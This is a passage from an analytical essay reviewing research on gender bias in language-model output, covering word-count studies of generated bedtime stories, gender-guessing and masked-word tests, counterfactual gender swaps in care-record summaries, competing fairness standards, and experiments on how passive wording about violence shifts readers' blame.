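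This doesn't show that newer models have lost the bias. The prompt told the model to go only by the student's experience and skills, and the biographies left it much less to invent than LABE's one-line prompts do. When Hossain and colleagues instead told the model to steer men and women towards typical jobs for their gender, the women's agentic share fell to 28.8%, while the men's hardly changed. (Students who wrote such plans without AI showed a gap of 11.7 points, but from only 20 plans for each gender.)

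*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counted agentic and communal words in résumés that models wrote in German, and also found no broad gender difference. Any résumé is mostly a list of achievements, so the format may leave little room for a difference.

### Stories for sons and daughters

*Once Upon a Bias*, from November 2026, covers newer models and returns to fiction. The team asked 16 models, from Llama 3 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. The prompt specified the storyteller (one of 12, such as a grandmother or a teacher), the family's country of origin (one of 35), and whether the child was male or female. Five attempts at each combination produced 62,873 usable stories.

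The team then counted words from published dictionaries of agency, communion and related traits. The changes below are for sons relative to daughters. They allow for the model, storyteller and country, and the intervals are the published ones converted from a logarithmic scale:

| Kind of word | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Change for sons | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
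| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% | +7.8% to +9.3% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% | −7.3% to −6.1% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% | +17.7% to +20.2% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% | +12.0% to +14.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% | −15.0% to −13.8% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% | −5.4% to −2.1% |

The intervals are narrow because there are many stories, but the differences are modest. A son gets about one extra agency word in every two stories. No parent would notice this in a single story, but a child who hears one every night might hear a couple of hundred more of these words in a year.

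One model gave too few usable stories to analyse separately. In all of the other 15, the balance of words shifted from communion towards agency when the child was a son, and the shift was statistically significant in all of them except Mistral 7B. The models differed in which words changed. Gemma 3 12B used about 10% more agency words for sons and no fewer communion words, whereas GPT-4.1 used about 6% fewer communion words and hardly any more agency words. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model, had the largest shift. Its ratio of agency to communion words was about 49% higher for sons, compared with 16% for all the models together.

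It's less clear what this means for the characters, because the counts cover every word in the story, whoever it describes. The main character of a story for a son may be a girl or an animal.

The team had three people compare 50 pairs of stories to check the word counts against human judgment. The readers agreed well with each other. Their ratings of communion correlated fairly well with the word counts (0.672), but the correlation for agency was only 0.249, with an interval that included zero. So there is reasonable evidence that readers would find the daughters' stories warmer, but much less evidence that they would find the sons' stories more active.

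The team also had GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, judge the same pairs. It agreed only weakly with the human readers, at 0.18 to 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance, so even a recent model can't safely replace human readers here.

### Letting the model choose the gender

These studies give the model a man or a woman and look at the language that follows. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, reversed this. They showed ten models 40 phrases in the style of a schoolchild, with spelling mistakes, and asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Half of the phrases were stereotypically feminine, such as one about a doll called Molly, and half were stereotypically masculine, such as one about a Superman figure. Each model saw each phrase ten times, with no memory of earlier answers.

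The first two columns of figures show how often the answer went against the stereotype. The last two follow from them by arithmetic, with non-binary writers counted as half a girl and half a boy:

| Model | Against stereotype, feminine phrases | Against stereotype, masculine phrases | All answers that fit | Girls among the writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 15.8% | 39.1% | 73% | 62% |
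| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 27.5% | 83% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.8% | 19.8% | 82% | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.5% | 8.5% | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.5% | 12.0% | 88% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9.3% | 90% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 16.0% | 13.5% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 88% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 31.5% | 3.8% | 82% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.1% | 1.3% | 84% | 35% |

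Bolzoni and Capraro focus on the asymmetry between the first two columns. Mistral and Sonnet gave masculine phrases to girls significantly more often than they gave feminine phrases to boys. Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini did the reverse, and the other five models showed no significant difference. Sonnet's asymmetry is no longer significant without the three pairs of control phrases that state the writer's gender outright. If we correct for the ten tests, only Mistral's and Gemini's asymmetries remain significant, and they point in opposite directions.

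The asymmetry doesn't measure how stereotyped a model is, however. There are as many feminine phrases as masculine ones, so

masculine phrases given to girls − feminine phrases given to boys = 2 × (share of girls among all writers) − 1

with each term written as a proportion. The asymmetry is therefore just another way of expressing how often the model imagines a girl. Grok and GPT-5.5 have almost none, because they imagine as many girls as boys, but at least 90% of their answers follow the stereotype, more than for any other model. Mistral has a large asymmetry and follows the stereotype least. The ten models differ a lot in which gender they tend to imagine, but they all share the stereotype. (The control phrases raise the share of answers that fit, since the stereotyped answer to those is simply correct.)

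Earlier studies also disagree about which gender models favour by default. *GenderBench* (2025) found that models from several companies behaved very similarly, all writing a disproportionate number of female characters. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that models strongly favoured men when the story prompt mentioned no traits. Differences in prompt wording probably explain much of this disagreement. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) tested whether adding uninformative context changes a model's choice of pronoun. According to Bolzoni and Capraro, such context can weaken or remove the link between the model's answers and gender stereotypes.

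This matters for a study whose prompts leave the gender open, because some models may write too few characters of one gender to compare. It doesn't directly affect agentivity, which is a rate per mention.

Bolzoni and Capraro also varied the gender of the person who suffers an action. They asked the models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Six of the ten models found it more acceptable to abuse a man. GPT-5.5's average was 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek always answered 7. If models are also reluctant to make women the victims of violence in stories, this would raise women's agentivity. But rating a moral dilemma is very different from writing a story, and the study doesn't test whether the ratings predict what models write.

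### A man guides a woman

An older test comes closer to measuring semantic roles because it puts men and women in the agent and patient positions of the same verb. In their paper on divorce proceedings, Dutta and colleagues gave three early language models sentences with a missing word. BERT assigned "man" a probability of 0.71 in "A ___ guides a woman", but assigned "woman" only 0.36 in "A ___ guides a man".

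They repeated this with 1,222 verbs that give the agent more power in Sap and colleagues' connotation frames. They also moved the blank to the end of the sentence, to see who would fill the patient's place. (They call this participant the theme.) The table gives the average probability of "man" opposite a woman, minus that of "woman" opposite a man:

| Model | Blank for the agent | Blank for the patient |
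|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Megatron | 0.30 | 0.03 |

A general bias towards the word "man" would have raised the figures in both columns, so the models' bias towards men seems specific to agents. The near-zero figures for patients are harder to interpret, because "A man guides a ___" could end in "team" or "horse", and if "man" and "woman" are both unlikely there, the difference between them has to be small.

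The test also can't show that power is the reason, because Dutta and colleagues report no results for verbs that give the agent less power, such as "implore". The models may favour male subjects for any verb. A similar problem affects the finding that language models associate men more strongly with verbs than with nouns. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* also found that verbs are more abstract than nouns, and that abstract words in general are more male-associated. Some of the link between men and verbs may therefore come from abstractness rather than action.

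BERT and its relatives are too old to represent current models, but the test would be easy to repeat on newer ones. A researcher could ask a chatbot to fill in the same blanks many times, with verbs of both kinds, and count the answers.

### One model, several measures

On nearly all of these measures, models link men with assertiveness and women with care, as one would expect from the gap in GPT-4's stories. The pattern appears in models from several companies and, in the phrase test, in models as recent as Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Current models therefore probably still write about men and women in somewhat different language, at least when a prompt leaves them free to invent the details.

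Whether models also make men the agents more often is a separate question, because the same model can show different patterns in different studies. In Xu and Wang's 500-word stories, GPT-4o made men and women grammatical subjects almost equally often, and the main character was usually a woman. Yet GPT-4o is one of the 15 models that shifted towards agency words in bedtime stories for sons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest shift in those stories, but in the phrase test only Mistral imagined a girl behind a masculine phrase more readily than Claude did. These results are compatible because the tasks differ, but nobody could have predicted one from the other. A difference in vocabulary is an equally poor guide to who does what to whom. Even within GPT-4's stories, men had the higher agency rates but women were more often the leaders in public places.

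Because the bedtime stories are short and their prompts and models are known, a researcher could easily generate a new set with the main character's gender specified, then count the agency words and label the roles in the same text. This would show, for each model, whether boys also do more in the stories that use more assertive language about them.

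## When is a gap due to gender, and when is it a stereotype?

If a careful count of new stories finds that the boys act more often than the girls, it is still unclear whether the characters' gender caused the difference and, if it did, whether anything is wrong with that. In Xu and Wang's stories, for example, the main character was usually a woman. The prompts left the positions open and varied the order of the names, so gender probably did cause that gap, but the gap goes against the stereotype that men take charge.

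### Somebody usually does more

In most stories about two people, one does more than the other. We can infer little about gender from the size of this gap unless we also know which gender it favours, because chance alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a story about a woman and a man has eight clauses, and a coin toss decides which of them is the subject of each. On average, one character will be the subject of 2.2 more clauses than the other, and it will be the woman as often as the man.

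Xu and Wang's stories about two women or two men are a better baseline than coin tosses. The characters were either equals, such as teammates, or people doing business with each other. This is how unequal the pairs were on average, with seven measures besides the subject counts. The percentages in the first three rows are shares of stories:

| Measure | Woman and man | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
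| One is the main character | 66.8% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| One has higher status | 45.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Only one has both strengths and faults | 22.5% | 23.2% | 23.7% |
| Difference in share of personality words about warmth | 25.3 points | 28.7 points | 24.8 points |
| Difference in positive minus negative personality words | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference in times as subject | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.66 |
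| Difference in emotion words | 16.9 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Difference in share of positive sentences | 25.6 points | 15.7 points | 17.2 points |

On the first five measures, mixed pairs are about as unequal as the others. The models single out a main character in about two thirds of stories whatever the characters' genders, so finding one in two thirds of the stories about a man and a woman is not evidence of bias. The small differences between the columns don't mean much, because the results from the three language models used as judges had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points for status.

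Measuring the size of a gap without its direction can also hide an effect of gender. Pairs of a woman and a man are no more likely than other pairs to have a main character, but when they do, it tends to be the woman.

Mixed pairs are more unequal on the last three measures, and Xu and Wang conclude that a difference in gender amplifies some inequalities. Pronouns may instead explain the extra inequality, because these are the three measures that require a parser to connect sentences to characters by name. In a story about Emma and Mia, "she" could be either of them, so a writer has to keep repeating both names. In a story about Emma and Noah, a writer can use "he" or "she" for long stretches, and one name may turn up far more often even if both characters do the same amount. Counting the pronouns too would show whether any extra inequality remains.

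### Changing only the gender

The most direct test is to change a character's gender and nothing else. Su and colleagues' prompts for stories about one character do this, because they differ only in whether the character is "a man" or "a woman". If the 30-point gap in agency rates isn't a labelling artefact, that one word caused it. Their prompts for shared stories are weaker evidence, because the wording is always "a man and a woman", and GPT-4 may give more to do to whoever comes first. Half of these prompts should have used "a woman and a man".

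The same idea works for longer inputs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, used it to test how models summarise notes about older people who need care. He relies on a definition called counterfactual fairness, under which a model is fair to a person if its output would be the same had only that person's gender been different. In symbols, with A for gender, X for everything else about the person and Ŷ for the output,

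P(Ŷ = y when gender is set to a | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ = y when gender is set to a′ | A = a, X = x)

for every possible output y. The condition is about probabilities because a language model can give two different summaries of the same text. One pair of summaries therefore proves nothing, and Rickman needed many:

1. He took social workers' descriptions of people's needs from a London local authority, written between 2010 and 2020.
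2. He removed those that wouldn't describe a comparable situation after a swap, such as notes about domestic violence or a mastectomy.
3. Llama 3 copied out each description with the spelling corrected, then rewrote the copy with the other gender.
4. He discarded any pair whose sentences differed in number or length, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman".
5. Four models summarised both versions of the remaining 617 records at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries.

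He also ran his three sentiment-scoring programs on the records before any model had summarised them. One gave different scores to texts that differed only in gender, so he dropped it.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women in themes, sentiment or single words. Those by Gemma, a Google model also from 2024, showed many. Here are some of the word counts:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
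|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the man as having "a complex medical history" and the woman as a lady living alone in a town house. In another, it listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but referred to the woman's "health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented illnesses and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million checks, so Gemma was mostly leaving things out of the women's summaries rather than adding things to the men's.

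The word "text" is so common in the women's summaries because Gemma often began them with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where the man's version had "Mr Smith has care needs". Rickman didn't label roles, but a labeller would normally make Mr Smith the ARG0 of "has" and the text the ARG0 of "describes". Men would then be agents more often than women, and the swap would prove that gender caused the gap. But Mrs Smith is no more passive than Mr Smith in any ordinary sense, so although introducing women indirectly may do harm, it doesn't stereotype them as passive.

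Llama 3 and Gemma are similar in age and size but gave different results, which is a good reason not to generalise from one model to others. When a study swaps genders, a new name can also suggest a different age, class or nationality, so the study should use several names for each gender. Some inputs have no sensible swap. Rickman accepts that summaries should sometimes differ by gender, and says that his method can't show how models treat the cases he removed.

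### Equal to what?

Once we know that gender caused a gap, we need a standard to judge it by. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that parity, where results are the same for men and women, is often the wrong standard. For example, the compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men, so a model that treats men and women alike on this question is mistaken. In 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks the paper reviewed, models were expected to ignore such differences between groups.

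Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which have a factual answer, from normative tests, which depend on a value that the researcher should state so that others can dispute it. Many benchmarks are instead what they call correlation tests, which don't specify whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. An example is comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". They consider these tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to decide when groups should be treated differently. A request for a short story about a woman in a kitchen looks very much like a correlation test.

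Su and colleagues adopt the distinction but class their own experiments as normative, because they think a model should avoid stereotypes unless the task calls for facts. They also tested three models on one practical task of each kind. In the normative task, the model advised a planning committee on which of two facilities to build, such as a sports field or a beauty salon, for a community that was 80% men or 80% women. They wanted the models to ignore the residents' gender, but DeepSeek cited links between gender and places in 52.5% of its answers, Qwen2 in 74% and GPT-4 in 94.5%. One answer recommended a mosque because 80% of the residents were Muslim, although the prompt had said only that 80% were men.

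In the descriptive task, the models had to profile the typical users of the same kinds of place, and Su and colleagues wanted the profiles to reflect the real gender balance. The profiles matched it at most 20% of the time, mainly because they didn't mention gender. So the models used gender where the researchers thought it irrelevant and omitted it where they thought it informative. Both of the researchers' judgements are debatable, because a profile without gender is incomplete rather than false, and a planner might say that residents' likely wishes do matter. Su and colleagues reply that building to those wishes would entrench the pattern, which is reasonable but still a value judgement.

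For invented stories, I expect most people would start from parity, with men and women being agents and patients equally often, and they would have good reason to. If a prompt says only that a man and a woman meet at a bus stop, no fact determines which of them helps the other, so any consistent lean toward one gender comes from the model. Parity across many stories also lets each story be as one-sided as its plot requires. But equal totals can hide very different kinds of action.

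Human writing is a better standard for judging what changes if a model replaces a human writer. A parent who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story might otherwise have read one from a book. If the book has a wider gap than the model's story, the child is better off with the model's story in this respect, even if it falls short of parity. But the result depends on which books we choose, and a story isn't fair just because it repeats a prejudice found in older books.

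Gaps in summaries, news reports and biographies should be judged against the facts. If a man assaulted a woman, a report that gives them equal shares of the action is wrong. In Rickman's study, accuracy and parity require the same thing, because the two versions of a record describe the same illnesses. Facts help much less in fiction. A story about soldiers in the Second World War may reasonably have more men than women, but this justifies a difference in how many men appear, not in how often each man or woman is the agent.

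### Villains, invalids and rescuers

Even where parity seems the right standard, higher agentivity for men does not necessarily portray them favourably. A murderer is also an agent, and men commit most of the villainous acts in novels. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts*, a set of experiments on news reports, notes that people tend to see men as more violent as well as more agentic. A model that keeps casting men as attackers will give them high agentivity while portraying them negatively.

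Under this objection, the stereotype has different victims but is still there. According to the same paper, rapes of men often go unreported because they clash with common ideas about masculinity. A study can count violent verbs separately to show how much of the men's lead comes from them.

Being a patient isn't always a bad thing. In "The nurse washed him, fed him and comforted him", the man is the patient of three verbs, and nobody is dominating him. If women in a model's stories are patients mainly because people look after them, it would be misleading to call them powerless. A list of the verbs would help identify such cases. It might also reveal a different stereotype, since a model that has men protect women in story after story is repeating the old idea that women need protection.

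In a rescue plot, one character has to act more than the other, but the rescuer doesn't have to be a man. Over many runs of a neutral prompt, the part should go to each gender about equally often. The plot better explains a gap when the user has fixed the parts, as in a request for a story about a king who saves his daughter. A study should leave such prompts out or also run them with the genders swapped. When the model has invented the plot, the plot is part of what the researcher is testing, so the researcher can't use it to explain away the gap.

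### What wording does to readers

A gap would matter less if the choice of agents and patients had no effect on readers. The most relevant experiments look at reports of violence, mostly against women, where wording can draw attention towards the attacker or away from him.

In *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence* (1995), Henley, Miller and Beazley classified 1,501 verbs from news stories and found that journalists used the passive more for rape and murder than for comparison verbs. They then gave 54 students mock news reports in the active or the passive. After reading passive reports, male students thought that violence against women had done less harm and that the attacker was less responsible. Female students' ratings of harm and responsibility showed no such effect, but the passive made both men and women more accepting of violence against women. With only 54 students, the difference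 between men's and women's ratings could easily be due to chance.

Niemi and Young (2016) ran a larger experiment. Their 343 readers each saw four accounts of sexual assault, two with a man and a woman and two with people of the same gender. For half of the readers the victim was the subject of about 75% of the sentences, and for the rest the attacker was. When the attacker was the subject:

- readers assigned about 3 percentage points less of the blame to the victim (95% interval 0.4 to 6.1);
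- they rated the victim as less responsible, by 0.44 on a seven-point scale (0.15 to 0.73);
- they were surer that the attacker had used force, by 0.72 on a seven-point scale (0.46 to 0.99).

Readers' moral values, such as the weight they gave to loyalty and authority, predicted victim blame about twice as strongly as the wording did. Wording and values predicted perceived force about equally.

The experiment changed Lisa's semantic role as well as the grammatical subject. She is the agent in one version, "Lisa accompanies him to his studio", and the patient in the other, "Dan takes her to his studio". Counting roles would therefore give her a higher agency score in the version that led readers to blame her more. This is the strongest reason not to treat high agentivity as good in itself.

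*The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) scores judges' opinions by how often the victim is the grammatical subject, and treats a higher score as a sign of victim-blaming. A study of stories, by contrast, would usually treat more female subjects as progress.

Wording can also reflect a writer's attitudes. *The impact of the #MeToo movement on language at court*, the published version of the study of judges, describes an experiment by Bohner (2001) in which participants watched a rape scene without commentary and then described it in writing. Those who used the passive more also held the victim more responsible. *Double standards in sentence structure* analysed news stories as well as narratives written for the study, and found that writers used the passive more when the perpetrator was male.

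Judging by the experiments on the passive, an attempt to reduce a model's agency gap could make its stories worse. The model could write "Maria was attacked" instead of "Paul attacked Maria". This would narrow the gap by removing a male agent, but Maria would still be a patient.

Only one of the reader studies, a small pilot, used text written by language models. It built on *Dead or Murdered?* (Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues, 2022), which studied how the wording of Italian news about femicide, the killing of women because they are women, affects perceived responsibility. The pilot, reported in *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3 and a smaller model, mBART, to rewrite sentences from such news to put more responsibility on the killer. Four women then rated the rewrites of 50 sentences on a ten-point scale.

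The basic version of mBART mostly copied the original sentences, and its output scored 2.1 for the killer's responsibility. GPT-3 scored 3.6 or 3.8 when its prompt included a few carefully chosen examples. The highest score, 4.5, went to a version of mBART given extra information about each crime, but its rewrites often strayed far from the original. GPT-3 sometimes increased the blame by making up details, which is a serious factual error. For example, given a sentence that mentioned only two deaths, it added a man who had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner.

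The pilot suggests that a model's wording can affect how much blame readers assign, as a journalist's can. It doesn't show that the ordinary gap in model stories affects anyone, because the researchers asked for wording that shifted blame and the readers judged single sentences about real crimes. No published experiment seems to have tested whether reading many stories with active men and passive women changes what people believe about men and women. Researchers could test this by giving readers a month of bedtime stories with the roles balanced or unbalanced.

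### Naming the harm

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on "bias" in language software and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. About 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on accuracy instead. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state what is harmful, how, to whom and why.

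Blodgett and colleagues separate two sorts of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources such as loans or jobs unfairly. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or leaves it out. In their review, 30 papers mentioned allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. They think representational harms matter in their own right, so a researcher doesn't need to invent a distant effect on hiring to justify a study of stereotypes.

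Rickman comes close to meeting their demand. He argues that a care manager who reads a summary that plays down a woman's illnesses may give her less help than a man with the same needs, or give it later. The harm, the people affected and the mechanism are all clear, though he didn't test whether care staff respond to the summaries this way. The harms that Su and colleagues describe mostly arise when planners rely on a model's output about who belongs where. It's much less clear whom the agency gap in a 30-word story would harm. Plausibly, children who read such stories may learn to see girls as people things happen to, which would be a representational harm. But counting roles can't show how long exposure to these stories affects children.

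Blodgett and colleagues also want researchers to involve the people whom the language affects. In *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), workshop participants labelled news about femicide and helped to revise the labels. The list of good practices included using active sentences that make the killer responsible, such as "he killed his wife", and showing the victim's agency, for example by mentioning her determined gaze. Counting roles would record the man as an agent in the first case and might miss the woman's agency in the second, since "her gaze is determined" has no agent.
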